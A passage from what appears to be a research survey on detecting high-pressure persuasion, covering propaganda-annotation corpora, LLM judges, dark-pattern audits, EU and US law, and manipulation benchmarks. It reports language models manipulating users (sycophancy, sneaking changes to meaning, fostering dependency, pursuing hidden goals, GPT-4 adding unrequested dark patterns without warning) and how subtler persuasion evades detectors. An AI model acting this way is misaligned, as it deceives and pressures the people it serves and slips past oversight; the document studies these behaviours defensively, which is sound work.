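SemEval ran another task in 2023 with a larger corpus, described in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023). About 40 annotators labelled some 1,600 articles in six languages for 23 techniques, following 60 pages of guidelines. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 before the annotators discussed their differences, well below the recommended minimum of 0.667. Even the two people who supervised the final labels had an alpha of only 0.59.

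The table compares the labels closest to the markers of high-pressure persuasion. The last column covers only cases where two annotators marked almost the same passage, so it leaves out passages that one of them missed.

| Label | Examples in the 2019 corpus | Winner's F1 in 2020, given the passage | Disagreement over the label in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 0.78 | 4% |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 367 | 0.47 | 9% |
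| Black-and-white fallacy (false dilemma) | 134 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 571 | 0.37 | 21% |
| Thought-terminating cliché (in 2023, "conversation killer") | 95 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Appeal to authority | 169 | 0.48 | 22% |
| Appeal to time | no such label | no such label | 33% |

Loaded language is the easiest marker to find, but it is weak evidence of pressure. A reporter can call something a massacre without hurrying anyone into a decision. Software did worse on the markers that are stronger evidence of pressure. The 2020 scores also overstate how well it can find markers in a full text, because the organisers had already picked out the passages. In a 2019 competition where teams had to both find and name eighteen techniques, the best F1 was about 0.25.

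False dilemmas seem to be hard to label mainly for people who haven't had enough practice. The half of the 2023 annotators with the better record of agreement disagreed over that label only 15% of the time. But the same half disagreed 75% of the time over "appeal to time", the label closest to false urgency. The 75% figure may rest on few examples, but Stefanovitch and Piskorski treat such a result as a sign that annotators need a clearer definition.

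They also report that some media analysts kept using background knowledge and checking facts, although the guidelines prohibited both and told annotators to look for patterns in the text. That rule makes it easier for annotators to agree, but it excludes the outside knowledge that a reader often needs to recognise a false dilemma.

The 23 propaganda labels also omit isolation, flattery followed by demands, and growing commitment, which are unlikely to appear in a news article addressed to thousands of readers. They omit guilt too, although *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, written for a later competition on Slavic languages, adds the appeal to pity, which is similar.

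### Three methods on one sentence

Suppose a chatbot selling the data course writes:

> Places are nearly gone, so either you join tonight or you go on making excuses.

The simplest way to detect the pressure is to search for listed words and phrases. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, use this method to score English text on fifteen dimensions, one of which is scarcity and urgency. They drew their first lists from theories of persuasion, had a language model suggest additions, and screened the results. The finished software uses fixed lists and rules and doesn't consult a language model. For most features the score is

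score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. The score for a dimension is the average of its features.

If one of the lists contained "nearly gone" and "tonight", the fifteen-word sample sentence would have two matches, or about 13 per 100 words, and would score almost 1 on that feature. If the same sentence ended an otherwise helpful 300-word reply, the rate would be 0.67 per 100 words and the score only 0.28. Such an index would be better at detecting isolated pressure if it scored each sentence separately.

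Word lists take little compute, and a reviewer can see exactly which words produced a score. When Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and the other low, people agreed with the index in 86% of 289 comparisons. Comparing two such texts is easier than deciding whether a single message contains a marker. The list in the example would also flag "The last train leaves tonight", and it would miss "I'd hate you to be still thinking about it when the door shuts." Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly on irony, implicit framing and arguments spread over several sentences.

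A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The winning team in the 2020 naming contest started with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general English text, and trained it on the labelled passages. The team then used the model to label new text and trained again on both sets of examples. A classifier can learn that "either you … or you …" often introduces a false dilemma, without anyone listing the phrase. GATE Cloud's public *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier* covers all 23 of the 2023 labels, so in principle it can detect both the false dilemma and the appeal to time in the sample sentence. But it was trained on news articles, which seldom press an individual reader to buy something by tonight. Rare labels are a problem for any trained classifier. The 2019 corpus had only 134 false dilemmas, too few to cover many of the ways to write one.

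An LLM judge can read the rest of the conversation along with the message. If the chatbot mentioned a June intake earlier, the judge could recognise that joining tonight isn't the only alternative to making excuses. It is also much more likely than a word list to recognise the remark about the door. But its labels can change with the instructions, and some models occasionally refuse to answer.

None of these methods can determine from the sentence alone whether the places really are nearly gone, though a judge with access to the college's booking page might be able to check.

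### Separating manipulation from rational persuasion

*SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three language models could judge if a whole message engages the reader's reasoning or bypasses it, which is a different task from finding individual devices. The 1,887 comments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Two of the researchers classed the comments as rational persuasion or manipulation and also named the technique. They practised on six batches of 50, discussing their differences after each, and reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 on the last two. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them, so most of the labels reflect one person's judgement.

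The models' accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. About 62% of the comments were rational persuasion, so labeling every comment that way would have scored 0.62. The best result came from GPT-4.1 with two examples of each class in the prompt. It caught 72% of the manipulative comments, and 66% of the comments it flagged were manipulative according to the human labels.

Small changes to the prompt could make a judge much stricter or more lenient. With only definitions in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 90% of the manipulative comments, with a precision of 0.53. Adding the examples lowered the share it caught to 59% and raised precision to 0.67. These figures imply that the share of all comments it called manipulative fell from about 64% to about 34%, compared with 38% in the human labels. Using either figure as an estimate of how much manipulation the forum contained would mostly measure the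 effect of the prompt.

Naming the manipulative technique was harder still. The best accuracy was 0.67, about what a judge would get by always answering "negative emotional appeal", because that technique made up two thirds of the test. The judge did recognise some of the other techniques, though. Only 18 comments in the dataset used scarcity, the category that includes urgency, so the study provides very little evidence about detecting false deadlines.

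Some of these errors may be disagreements about where manipulation begins. Kong and colleagues class appeals to authority as manipulation, yet "my doctor advised against it" can be a good reason. The way they chose the comments, however, may have made the test easier. They used two older language models to pick likely examples, and kept only comments that both models had put in one of the two classes. Even so, at least a third of the comments they picked as probable manipulation didn't end up with that label.

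Single comments also can't show anything that develops over several turns. Kong and colleagues contrast their data with MentalManip, a 2024 dataset by Yuxin Wang and colleagues that labels manipulation in film conversations. Film dialogue can show one character gradually manipulating another, but screenwriters usually want the audience to notice. A detector that did well on films could still miss a chatbot that finds a gentle reason to dismiss each friend a user mentions.

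### Overt and subtle persuasion by machines

People wrote all of those texts. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether machine-written persuasion is harder to detect. Its dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. To build it, the researchers asked four language models for four new versions of each of a set of persuasive texts written by people. One version was a paraphrase, one made the persuasion subtler, and one made it stronger. For the fourth, the model wrote a new persuasive text from only a one-sentence factual summary. Trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts and found that 98% met the criteria for persuasion.

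The same four models then labelled each text as persuasive or not. The table gives the range of their F1 scores.

| Persuasive texts | English news | English posts by diplomats | English Reddit comments | News in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.74–0.76 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Paraphrased | 0.70–0.76 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Made subtler | 0.40–0.65 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.49–0.63 | 0.42–0.70 |
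| Made stronger | 0.80–0.82 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Written from a summary | 0.81–0.90 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.80–0.94 |

On average across the English texts, F1 was about 10% higher for texts written from a summary than for the human originals, 5% higher for the strengthened versions, and 20% lower for the subtler versions. The pattern was similar in every language. Modzelewski and colleagues suspect that models overdo the obvious cues when asked to persuade. The models used more comparatives and superlatives when strengthening a text, and generally more commands when writing from a summary. If deployed chatbots behave the same way, one instructed to sell hard may be easier to detect than a human seller.

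The scores overstate how well the judges detected persuasion, because half of the texts in each test were persuasive. A judge that labelled every text persuasive would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The judges did no better than that on the human Reddit comments. GPT-4.1 Mini had the lowest score for subtle English news, 0.40, which on evenly split texts means it missed more than half of the persuasive ones. All four judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

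It is less clear how much the misses matter. When the models made a text subtler, they used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. "Join tonight or go on making excuses" might become "Some people find that waiting makes it harder to begin." The second version puts less pressure on the reader, so a detector of high-pressure persuasion could reasonably not flag it. But if it persuaded people just as much, a company could hide its chatbot's influence by asking for a gentler tone. Modzelewski and colleagues didn't measure the effect on readers, so their results don't show whether the subtler texts were less persuasive.

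The researchers also generated new versions of only the persuasive texts, and the non-persuasive half of each test was still written by humans. The study therefore doesn't show how often the judges would flag a chatbot's ordinary, neutral replies, which is very important to know when monitoring a chatbot.

### False alarms when markers are rare

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's messages contain a false deadline. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, which is another name for recall, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it leaves 95% of the other messages unflagged. Out of 10,000 messages:

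- 100 contain a false deadline, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 don't, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 495.

Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages (about 15%) contain a false deadline. On a service that sends a million messages a day, the detector would raise 58,500 flags, more than anyone could read, and 49,500 of them would be false alarms. If the company showed each flag to the user as a warning, about five warnings in six would be wrong, and users would probably learn to ignore them.

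The same detector would look excellent on a test set in which half of the messages contained a false deadline, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. GPT-4.1's results on SafePersuasion would likewise look worse if manipulation were rarer. Its best figures imply a specificity of about 77%, so if 1% of messages were manipulative and it performed just as well, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Real chat should be easier to judge, since most messages aren't trying to persuade anyone, whereas every comment in SafePersuasion was.

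Higher specificity raises the share of correct flags far more than higher sensitivity does. If the detector in the example caught every false deadline, the share would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it kept its sensitivity of 90% but had a specificity of 99.9%, the share would be about 90%. A second check can also raise the share. If another detector with the same accuracy checked the 585 flagged messages, about 106 would remain flagged, 81 of them (77%) correctly, assuming the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But two LLM judges working from the same definition may well wrongly flag the same messages, such as those with real deadlines.

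Monitors often want to know how common a marker is, not which messages contain it. Simply counting flags would give 5.85% in this example, nearly six times the true figure. One can correct for the known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. A small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make this estimate impossible. If the rate were really 4% instead of 5%, the detector would flag 4.86% of messages, and the formula, still using 5%, would give a share of false deadlines slightly below zero.

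Comparing two versions of a chatbot with the same detector is safer, but a large change can still look small. If the new version used false deadlines twice as often, the share of flagged messages would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%. Mentioning real deadlines more often could produce the same rise without any extra pressure, so someone would have to read a sample of the flagged messages from each version to tell which had happened.

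A reviewer who reads only the flagged messages can't find what the detector missed. In the example, ten false deadlines remain among 9,415 unflagged messages, and a reviewer reading these in random order would need to read about 856, on average, to find the first.

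## What audits of websites and apps show about detection

Before chatbots could write a convincing sales pitch, researchers were auditing online shops and learning which kinds of pressure software can detect from text alone and which require other evidence. For example, a reader usually can't tell from a single message whether a course is nearly full, but an auditor can check the website again the next day.

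### The first dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, wrote that dark patterns are carefully designed to trick people, using an understanding of psychology, whereas ordinary bad design comes from laziness or mistakes. He asked other designers for examples and founded a website about dark patterns. The site later changed its name to Deceptive Patterns on the advice of a World Wide Web Foundation project, but many researchers still use the old term.

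Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, analysed 118 examples and described five strategies. Nagging interrupts people repeatedly. Obstruction makes a task, such as cancelling a subscription, harder than necessary. Sneaking hides or delays relevant information. Interface interference makes some options more prominent than others. Forced action requires people to do something extra, such as opening an account, before they can continue.

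Many of these designs work through layout, but four common ones put pressure on people through words. A countdown timer shows a deadline, and a low-stock notice states that few items remain. An activity message describes what other customers are supposedly doing, such as "35 people added this item to cart". A refusal button can make people insult themselves, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price", a design Brignull named confirmshaming. Among the markers from cults and hard selling, the timer and the notice correspond to urgency, the activity message to social pressure, and the button to guilt.

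### A crawl of 11,000 shops

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, searched for such patterns across the web. They began with 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial service to pick out the shops and kept those in English, which left 19,455. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of them. The rest of the work had six steps:

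1. A second crawler acted like a customer. It chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to the checkout, but didn't pay. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.
2. The software cut each page into small blocks of visible text, including text that appeared only briefly. This produced about 13 million blocks.
3. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder and removed duplicates, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same text. About 1.3 million blocks remained.
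4. A clustering algorithm grouped blocks that used similar words. It didn't decide which were dark patterns, but its 10,277 clusters gave people far less to read.
5. One researcher scanned the clusters and kept 1,768 that might be relevant.
6. Two researchers checked 200 of those for dark patterns, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and the team settled the disagreements. One researcher then checked the rest.

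The two researchers agreed with each other much more than the propaganda annotators had, even allowing for the different statistics used to measure agreement. Shops reuse the same phrases, and the researchers could look at screenshots or visit the site when they needed context.

They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shops, about 11% of those they checked, and popular shops were more likely to have them. The six kinds of verbal pressure in the table make up 90% of the patterns, partly because they examined only text and so missed most tricks of colour and layout.

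| Pattern | Typical wording | Number found | Number shown to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stock notice | "Only 3 left in stock" | 632 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | "Your cart will expire in 10:00 minutes" | 393 | 157 |
| Activity message | "90 people have viewed this product" | 313 | 29 |
| Confirmshaming | "No thanks, I hate saving money" | 169 | no factual claim to check |
| Limited-time message | A sale that ends "soon", with no date | 88 | no count |
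| High-demand message | A warning that items in the cart are selling out quickly | 47 | no count, but 38 appeared whatever the product |

Mathur and colleagues counted every timer as a dark pattern, including any that were accurate. They acknowledged that people may disagree about some of these, such as a timer showing how long a customer has to order and still get free shipping.

To find false countdown timers, the researchers sent the crawler back every four hours for five days and joined the screenshots of each timer into a video to see what happened when time ran out. They classed a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the deadline. About 40% of the timers were deceptive by this definition.

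To check stock notices, the researchers set aside numbers that stayed the same between visits, since those gave no sign of deception, and investigated how the other shops produced theirs. Sixteen shops lowered the number on a fixed schedule, whatever anyone bought, and one picked a random number each time the page loaded. In the code behind activity messages, the researchers found random counts of people "currently viewing" a product and, on one second-hand clothing site, made-up customer names and locations. They left out messages generated by a shop's server because they couldn't see how the server produced them.

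The low counts for stock notices and activity messages are therefore minimums. Anyone can test a countdown timer by waiting for it to run out, but checking a stock count requires the shop's private records. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside EU regulators. They found that software alone can't check a low-stock message against the real inventory, so investigators may have to request information from the business or inspect it.

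Even a true notice can mislead. One shoe shop showed "You just missed it" on every sold-out product, including some that had been out of stock for days. Confirmshaming, such as "No thanks, I hate saving money", is easier to judge because there is no factual claim to check and a reader can recognise the guilt from the wording alone.

Many shops bought these messages from outside companies. Mathur and colleagues traced activity messages to 22 such companies, whose code was present on 1,066 of the shops. One company advertised that its plugin "will create fake orders of the selected products". Auditors can therefore learn something about a thousand shops by examining 22 suppliers. The same may be true of sales chatbots, because many companies build them on a few models, although each company adds its own instructions.

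### Automated detectors

People made the final decisions in that crawl, and later researchers have tried to automate them, often using screenshots. *AidUI* (2023) describes an early system that combined text, icons, colour and layout and reached an average F1 of 0.65 on a set of 301 dark patterns. *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (2025) tested AidUI again on a collection of about 7,000 and found an overall F1 of 0.59 on mobile screens and 0.32 on web pages. Part of the drop came from categories that AidUI could not recognise.

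The same paper introduced a newer detector, DPGuard, which uses a small image classifier to discard harmless screens and GPT-4o to name the pattern on the rest. Its overall F1 was 0.73 on mobile screens and 0.50 on web pages. Much of the mobile score came from harmless screens, which DPGuard recognised almost perfectly. When every category counts equally, the scores fall to 0.44 and 0.35. For "toying with emotion", the category closest to guilt and fear, F1 was 0.31 on mobile screens and 0.59 on web pages.

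*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reports much better results for its own detector, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. The detector wrongly flagged some pop-ups whose marketing was assertive but legitimate. It also missed patterns several clicks into a site, where its crawler didn't reach, and its precision declined as new slang and coercive phrases in other languages came into use.

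An agent that can click through a site should do better with such sequences. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built such an agent on GPT-5 and ran it on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californians have a legal right to see what a broker holds about them. The agent had to find out how to request this data, fill in the form without submitting it, and record any of eight dark patterns it found.

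Sun and colleagues compared the agent's answers with human labels for 100 of the sites. With only definitions in the prompt, the agent had a precision of 61% and a recall of 60%. When they also told it to act as an auditor, it flagged more patterns, which raised its recall to 73% but lowered its precision to 50%. Adding examples raised precision to 80%. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised it to 88%, though this last gain could be due to chance. The researchers had based many of the examples on the same 100 sites, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

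The agent did best with patterns it could see on a single screen. It caught 91% of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps, but only about 40% of the cases where a site hid information. To notice that something is missing, an agent has to open collapsed sections and remember what it read on other pages. The agent completed the process on only 81% of the sites, and crashes and anti-bot checks caused about half of the failures. The accuracy figures exclude all the sites where it didn't complete the process.

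A detector's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers score each step or the whole task. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), a second language model looked for dark patterns while an agent carried out tasks on websites. Depending on the model, it correctly identified the pattern at 32% to 71% of steps, and at least once in 63% or more of tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 39% and 63%. The whole-task figure is the relevant one for an audit after the event, but someone who wants a warning before they pay needs the detector to be right at that particular step.

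### Mild and aggressive pressure

These audits don't measure whether dark patterns change what people do. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested that on representative samples of American consumers. Participants took an online survey that seemed to be about privacy, but according to Deceptive Patterns, most of the questions were decoys for a test at the end. The test offered participants identity-theft protection. They believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and told them the truth afterwards.

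The control group could accept or decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as recommended and offered "other options" instead of a plain refusal. People who wanted to refuse then had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people couldn't leave until a timer ran out, followed by a confusingly worded question.

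According to slides that Strahilevitz presented to California's privacy agency, CPPA (2022), 11% of the control group signed up, compared with 26% of people who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. If people who quit the survey count as refusals, the figures are 11%, 25% and 37%, which implies that about one in eight people who saw the aggressive version quit.

Luguri and Strahilevitz found a strong backlash against the aggressive version and none against the mild one, even though the mild version more than doubled sign-ups. A company that watched only for complaints and abandoned purchases would therefore have no reason to remove the mild version. Mild pressure may also be harder to detect, because LLM judges did worst on the subtler texts in the research on persuasive writing.

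Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. Other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to recognise dark patterns, but someone may recognise a trick and still give in to it.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act immediately had no detectable effect on sign-ups. A search for high-pressure phrases would have found these urgent messages but could have missed the hidden information. However, the experiment tested only one kind of urgent message for one service, identity-theft protection, which few people need immediately. A warning about the last hotel room in town might be more effective.

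### From fixed pages to conversations

A chatbot can write "only three left" just as a shop can, so the same verbal patterns apply to chat, and the facts still need checking. The audit methods work less well. Mathur and colleagues could return to a page and find the same timer, whereas a chatbot generates new text for each user. An auditor can repeat the same conversation a hundred times and count the replies that contain a false deadline, but the resulting rate applies only to that conversation and that version of the model. Clustering would also save less work, because a chatbot can word a deadline in far more ways than a shop's template can.

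Returning later to a chatbot is still useful. If it warns one simulated customer on Monday that the price will rise at midnight, and on Thursday quotes another the same price with the same warning, Monday's warning was probably false. Examining the instructions and data that the company gave the chatbot is a rough substitute for reading a page's code. If nothing in them mentioned how many places were left, the chatbot made up "two places left", even if the number happens to be right. Outside researchers seldom have access to those records, but a regulator may be able to demand them.

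Conversations also develop in response to what the user says. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) stresses that a chatbot shapes its users' trust and consent turn by turn. Confirmshaming on a website uses the same words for everyone, but a chatbot can ask why someone is hesitating and then use that reason to pressure them. An auditor whose simulated user accepts every offer would miss this. The simulated user has to hesitate, mention a friend who disagrees, refuse, and try to leave, which is when some companion apps apply pressure. The auditor then has to judge the conversation as a whole. Sun and colleagues' agent was weakest at this kind of task, where the evidence was scattered across several pages.

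Benchmarks such as *DarkBench* (2025) use the same prompts for every model, which makes tests more consistent and models easier to compare. However, a fixed set of prompts can't cover everything a customer might say.

Existing detectors are still useful because language models also build websites, which auditors can crawl like any others. *SusBench* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4 consistently created websites with dark patterns that the developer hadn't asked for, and gave no warning about them.

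### What the law requires someone to prove

Finding a dark pattern doesn't establish that anyone has broken the law. One consumer-protection official, to whom the term meant nothing, told Rossi and Parkin, "what I'm interested in is something that violates the law." The officials in their study used software to choose where to look, but none of them thought it could prove a violation without human judgement. They also needed evidence that would survive a challenge in court, such as time-stamped screenshots. For a chatbot, this means saving the original conversation, because it may not be reproducible.

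The main laws require different kinds of proof:

| Law | Who it covers | What a regulator must show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies and others that supply or use AI systems in the EU | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, by impairing informed choice; a decision the person would not otherwise have made; and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Applies since February 2025 |
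| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | Applies since February 2024 |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, on false time limits | Businesses dealing with consumers | A false statement that an offer is available only for a very limited time, made to get an immediate decision | Applies, but the Commission has proposed replacing it |
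| US Federal Trade Commission Act, deception | Most businesses | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | In force |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, unfairness | Most businesses | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | In force |

Article 5 would be hard to apply to the pressing reply about the data course. A transcript could help show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, but a regulator would also need evidence that the technique impaired the person's judgement and changed their decision. A wasted $900 also might not count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if a chatbot used the same pressure to stop someone from seeking medical treatment.

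Article 25 doesn't require proof of harm, but it covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store what their users post and make it public. A college's own sales chatbot probably isn't an online platform. The article also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. False deadlines, for example, are covered by consumer law.

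The directive's rule on false time limits comes closest to the definition of false urgency. A regulator must show that the deadline was false and was meant to rush the customer, but doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or would otherwise have waited. The evidence needed is therefore much like what Mathur and colleagues collected by watching timers run out.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the directive and move most of its content into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness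 Act*, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think it is not yet clear how well the act would protect consumers where AI agents are involved.

In the United States, a regulator can challenge a false deadline as deceptive without proving that the seller intended to deceive. Mathur and colleagues considered the plainly deceptive practices they identified to be unlawful under both American and EU law. A regulator challenging pressure based on a true deadline would have to meet the unfairness test, and the seller could reply that the buyer was free to close the chat. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that courts could also let individual buyers cancel contracts they agreed to after exposure to dark patterns. Odorizzi sought a similar remedy when he asked the court to undo his resignation.

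## Benchmarks that score language models for manipulation

Manipulation benchmarks give many models the same prompts or conversations, and an LLM judge usually scores the replies. The scores measure how prone a model is to manipulate, not how well its manipulation works, because the benchmarks don't test how the replies affect people's decisions.

The benchmarks differ most in conversation length. *DarkBench* and its extension, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), score a model's reply to a single prompt. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a hidden goal and four turns to pursue it. *Spiral-Bench* (Paech) and *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) use longer conversations in which the user's ideas become grander or more delusional. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise manipulative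 replies, which is a different skill from not writing them.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Who plays the user | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | 660 single prompts | Nobody, since there is only one message | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, separately |
| DarkBench+ | 2,088 single prompts in Chinese and English | Nobody | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash, by majority vote |
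| CogManip | 1,000 scenarios of four turns, each with a hidden goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Spiral-Bench | 30 conversations of 20 turns | Kimi K2 | GPT-5 |
| The Psychogenic Machine | 16 conversations of 12 turns | A fixed script | GPT-4o mini |
| DarkPatterns-LLM | 401 harmful replies to classify | Nobody | Human experts supplied the correct labels |

The next table matches their categories to five markers of high-pressure persuasion. "Partly" means that a broader category could include the marker.

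| Benchmark | False dilemma | False urgency | Grandiose stakes | Guilt | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | No | No | No | No | No |
| DarkBench+ | Partly: sophistry, in reasoning models only | No | No | No | No |
| CogManip | Partly: hiding alternatives | Yes | Partly: predictions of disaster | Yes: emotional blackmail | Yes: dependency |
| Spiral-Bench | No | No | Yes: escalation and delusion reinforcement | No | No |
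| The Psychogenic Machine | No | No | Yes: delusion confirmation | No | Partly: helping a user withdraw from family |
| DarkPatterns-LLM | No | Partly: scarcity framing | No | Partly: emotional coercion | No |

No benchmark has a separate category for false dilemmas, and only CogManip has one for false urgency. A model could do well on most of these tests and still write the high-pressure reply about the data course.

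### Single prompts

*DarkBench* tests 14 models with prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Some prompts were written by hand, and the rest were generated by language models in the same style and then reviewed. Each model gave one reply to each prompt, and three LLM judges labelled every reply. Human annotators also labelled 1,680 of the replies, and the paper uses these labels to report a Cohen's kappa for each judge.

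| Category | What counts | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kappa with humans (GPT-4o, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% | 49% | 0.42, 0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 49% | 0.66, 0.62 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 56% | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization | Posing as a person | 35% | 18% | 0.69, 0.75 |
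| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 15% | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% | 4% | 0.73, 0.57 |
| All six | | 48% | 32% | 0.71, 0.75 |

The paper's main result, that 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, matches GPT-4o's labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels give 43% and Claude's give 32%. GPT-4o's labels agreed least with human labels on the most common category. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages, since all three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate. These figures don't estimate how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke them.

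Little of this is verbal pressure. In a typical sneaking prompt, the user asks the model to correct the grammar of "Traditional news outlets are obsolete and irrelevant today." A reply that softened the opinion would count as sneaking, but it wouldn't push the user toward anything. In many of the harmful-generation prompts, the user asks outright for harmful content, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets, so a model that complies is giving them what they requested.

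User retention is the category closest to the methods of cults. When a user asked whether the model could talk to them every day, Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, whereas Claude 3 Opus said it couldn't commit to that. Cult recruiters often begin with warmth and apply pressure later, when they use the friendship to ask for something, so a test that ends after one reply misses that stage.

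The researchers considered fake urgency, fake scarcity and confirmshaming but left them out, reasoning that chatbots seldom use these tactics, for instance because they don't generally make time-limited offers. The paper reports no measurement to support this. It may well be true of a general-purpose assistant, but a company can set up the same model to sell products with a few lines of instructions. The paper also suggests that confirmshaming may be common in models designed to push subscriptions.

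*DarkBench+* scores nearly 40 models in ten categories, divided into 24 subcategories. One new category is asymmetry abuse, in which a model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Another is substantive evasion, or dodging a difficult question. Two more apply only to reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before they answer. These are credibility hijacking, in which the display of reasoning makes an answer seem more reliable than it is, and sophistry, which includes deliberate logical fallacies. Sophistry could include false dilemmas, but the published sophistry rate of about 27% doesn't separate them from other fallacies.

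Asymmetry abuse is relevant to selling because a customer who admits to knowing nothing about data analysis is easier to mislead about a course on it. The paper reports an average rate of 17.8%. However, a model can do this without pressuring the customer, for example by recommending the wrong product and allowing a week to buy it.

The overall rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, but the gap was much larger for some models. Claude Sonnet 4, without its reasoning mode, had a rate of 20% in Chinese and 14% in English, while Google's Gemma 3 27B had 37% in Chinese and 44% in English. User retention was again very common, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English.

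The two studies used different prompts, categories and judging rules, so the fall from 48% to about 29% does not show progress. GPT-4o was in both, and its rate was 55% on DarkBench but only 20% to 23% on DarkBench+, though the second study may have used a later version of the model. DarkBench+ also excluded replies in which a model refused on safety grounds, so a model that refused most of the worst requests got no credit for it and was scored only on the requests it answered.

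DarkPatterns-LLM tests how well language models detect harmful replies. Asif and colleagues asked six models to classify harmful replies as safe or unsafe and to name the kind of harm. On average, the models were most accurate on physical harm (84%) and least accurate on harm to autonomy (71%), which covers deception and coercive persuasion. As described in the paper, the test used only the harmful reply from each pair, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have made no mistakes in the safe-or-unsafe classification. The results therefore don't show how often these models would wrongly flag good advice.

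### A hidden goal and four turns

CogManip is the only one of these benchmarks that scores urgency, guilt and isolation separately. Yue and colleagues built it from 200 scenarios in each of five areas: emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions, and decisions where the rules are unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated most of the scenarios, and people removed the unsuitable ones. Each scenario specifies a user, their weaknesses, a dilemma and an opening question.

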